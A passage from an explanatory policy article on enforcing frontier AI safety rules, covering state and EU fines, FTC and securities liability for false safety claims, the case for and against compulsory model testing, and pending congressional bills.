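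Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have given companies a direct legal incentive to join voluntary schemes. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would have counted as complying with part of the law if it accepted the EU code's safety requirements or signed a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. A CAISI agreement might have qualified, and joining federal testing would then have saved a company some of the work of complying with state law.

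### What the fines amount to

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. At that rate, the company would take in enough to pay a $1 million fine in about ten and a half minutes.

| Penalty | Amount | Time a company with $50 billion in revenue takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| New York's charge for a year without a filed statement | $365,000 | 4 minutes |
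| Maximum state fine, first violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| Maximum fine for a later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| California's maximum before legislators cut it | $10 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The state fines apply per violation, and the California text does not define how to count violations. If the attorney general proved 100 violations, the maximum fine would be $100 million, or about 18 hours of OpenAI's sales. For a developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold, a single $1 million fine would also equal about 18 hours of sales. Relative to sales, the fixed maximum per violation is therefore about a hundred times larger for the smallest company covered than for one the size of OpenAI. The EU's percentage-based maximum avoids this disparity for companies with turnover above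 €500 million. Below that level, the maximum is €15 million, which can exceed 3% of turnover.

Under Gary Becker's rule for expected penalties, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter a company that could save $5 million by skipping a risk assessment, even if the attorney general were certain to find out. A $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the chance of detection exceeded one in 300.

### Orders, lawsuits and delay

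The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, etailment reported. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data-protection company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

Whether a suspension order costs a developer more than the maximum fine depends on how long the order lasts. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from Europe, would earn about $27 million a day there. It would have to lose all its European sales for about 55 days before the loss matched the maximum fine. A shorter suspension would cost less directly, though customers might move to a rival and stay there.

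Outsiders cannot sue a developer simply for breaking the state laws, because only the attorney general can seek the fines. Employees in California can sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* warned company lawyers that such cases could be costly. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so a salesperson who learned of a hidden test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

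Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* pointed out that a company could also lose the goodwill of AI users over a violation. Because the fines are so small, this loss may be the larger penalty. A court finding that a developer lied about safety would give customers and journalists much firmer evidence than a missing system card does.

### What has changed so far

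The most detailed study of SB 53's first year is *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi (2026) and a large group of co-writers led by Scott Singer. It is a guide to putting the law into practice and does not measure whether companies became safer. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The writers think California still needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. They also note that one of them has since moved to the state office that receives incident reports and another to Anthropic.

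There seems to have been no public enforcement action under SB 53 by early December. That could mean developers complied or officials did not detect violations. The emergency office's first report on incidents is due from January 2027, but it will contain only anonymised totals. New York's first report follows in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

Even if every developer complied with SB 53, it would be hard to credit the law. Its text states that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as codifying what leading companies say they do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the wider process a "coevolution" between governments and companies. Any effect of the law should therefore be easiest to see among developers that used to publish late.

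A large developer that published its system card weeks after release, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now break the law if the model was above the compute threshold, because the report must appear by the time of release. Calling the model "experimental", as Google did in 2025, would be a weak excuse. The law exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and giving it to millions of free users is unlikely to qualify. Researchers could look for the law's effect by comparing publication dates before and after January 2026, although the EU code and public criticism would also have influenced those dates.

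Europe provides clearer evidence about enforcement. Providers of new general-purpose models had to publish summaries of their training data from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks on compliance, Mondaq reported. Evidently, a legal duty without a penalty had not been enough to make many companies comply. The compliance rate is unknown because it is unclear how many companies did comply, and some of the 30 may have had only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027.

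A second set of requests, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, monitoring and independent outside evaluations. Sources variously date the first requests to 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), 29 August (Mondaq) and 1 September (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). In November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

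The Commission does not seem to have fined a model developer under the Act yet. But companies now have to answer questions about outside testing and can be fined for misleading answers, which no American pledge had achieved.

### How law can enforce a voluntary promise

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may also break the law if it misled people about the commitment. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a system card falsely claimed that outsiders had tested a model, that might qualify. A vague promise to the president would be harder to challenge, because few consumers rely on such a promise when they choose a chatbot.

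The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose an order and seek large penalties if the company breaks it. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about privacy. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. That was about 9% of its previous year's revenue, three times the maximum percentage the EU can fine AI developers. Penalties under this route can be severe, but they can also be slow, as this one came seven years after the order.

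In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios. An inquiry doesn't prove wrongdoing, but it gives developers a reason to check that their public statements about safety are true.

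Securities law similarly lets investors who buy shares in a stock market listing sue over a material false statement in the registration documents, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection that companies normally have for forecasts doesn't cover a first listing. So Anthropic could face claims from shareholders if its prospectus described a safety test that never happened. Courts often dismiss suits over general assurances such as "we take safety seriously", so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

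Contracts can make the promise more exact. For example, a hospital could require its supplier to have an outside body test each new model, and could end the contract if the supplier did not. Under the False Claims Act, the federal government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly lies about meeting an important condition of a federal contract. The Joint Commitment gives the public no such right, because normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

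The state laws go further by penalising a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework or makes a materially false statement about it. Honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt. If a framework promises four weeks of outside testing and the company allows only one, the attorney general can seek a fine even though no law required four weeks.

The developer can avoid that risk by promising less. California lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic would probably have met that condition when it withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026. It had also published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. Breaching the voluntary policy would not trigger the penalty for failing to follow the legal framework, though a false statement about either could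 still be unlawful.

Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits should help from 2028, particularly if auditors compare the commitments in a company's framework with its internal records.

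### The case for compulsory testing

The simplest argument for compulsory testing is that it reaches companies that would refuse to volunteer. Voluntary testing is likely to miss developers that care little about their reputation, and they may be the ones officials most need to examine.

A rule would also address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. A 30-day test that applied to every developer would delay all of them, so none would lose its place in the market by cooperating. This works only where the law applies. An American rule could cover foreign models sold in the United States, but it couldn't easily stop people from downloading an open model published elsewhere.

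Supporters also expect laws to last longer than promises, because a legislature has to vote to change a law, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its policy by publishing a new document. Recent changes to AI laws weaken this argument. New York cut the RAISE Act's fines by 90% before the law took effect, and an EU amending law delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, more than a year after their original date. The public can at least see such changes and identify who voted for them.

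OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for compulsory tests in May 2023, telling a US Senate committee that the government might require licences and tests for the most capable models. He suggested specific tests that a model would have to pass before release. In March 2025 OpenAI took a less demanding position, asking the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership that would also protect developers from state laws. Its leaders' calls for oversight in 2026 were therefore partly a return to its earlier position, and they coincided with growing public alarm.

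### The case against

The American states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warned that few models then exceeded this threshold and that risky models could fall below it. Their warning now looks right. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. Unless the states count operations differently, their duties to report on each frontier model don't apply to some of the most capable models available. The EU's lower threshold may well cover them.

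From 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. New York's financial regulator can add reporting requirements, but it is unclear whether its rulemaking power lets it change the definition of a frontier model. A threshold based on test results would follow capabilities more closely, but a developer might not know whether the law covered a model until training was nearly finished.

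*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's report on the three states, favours compulsory disclosure as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure rules let companies improve their methods without waiting for a new law, but they also let a careless company keep a poor method if it describes the method accurately.

Another objection is that compulsion encourages companies to do the minimum. A developer that trusts CAISI may give it a model without safeguards and let its own engineers help the testers, while one that sees the tester as an enforcer may have its lawyers approve every answer. A carefully drafted statute could reduce this problem by specifying the model version, the length of access and the technical help that testers must receive. It could not make engineers report worrying results that nobody asked about, which is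 a good reason to protect staff who do.

Rules may also favour large companies, which can more easily afford compliance. The state laws limit this advantage by placing most duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. This exemption is risky because a small company with an exceptionally capable model would escape the main duties. A better rule for testing might depend on capability alone, with the government paying small developers' testing costs.

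The weakness of current tests is a harder problem. Suppose 2 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test detects 80% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones. For every 100 models, it would flag an average of 1.6 dangerous ones and 9.8 safe ones. If officials blocked every flagged model, they would stop about six safe models for each dangerous one and let a fifth of the dangerous models through.

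This argument is strong against making release depend on a single test, but much weaker against a duty to allow testing. Officials could look more closely at a model that a test flagged, and even an imperfect test may find flaws that the developer can fix. Compulsory access would also let testers examine more models and learn which of their methods work. Many opponents of licensing could accept such a rule, though they might reasonably fear that a later government would turn it into a requirement to get approval before release.

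### Proposals before Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The differences that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* follow the dispute over access and approval.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards, which could leave officials to decide case by case what counts as dangerous. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe a model during development instead of getting it for a few weeks before release. It would also make developers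 liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current pace, developers would replace their best models several times before then.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so companies could not use them to avoid the Illinois audits. A fourth bill, which senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reported. A year-long violation could cost up to $91 million. That is about 16 hours of sales for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but the daily fine would still make delay more expensive.

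Demis Hassabis's proposed AI standards body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines firms and can expel them, while a federal agency oversees it. FINRA can hire specialists at industry salaries and revise technical rules faster than Congress can. But its power comes from a law that requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. An AI standards body without such a law would have no power over a developer that refused to join, and its largest members might also write tests that suited their own models.
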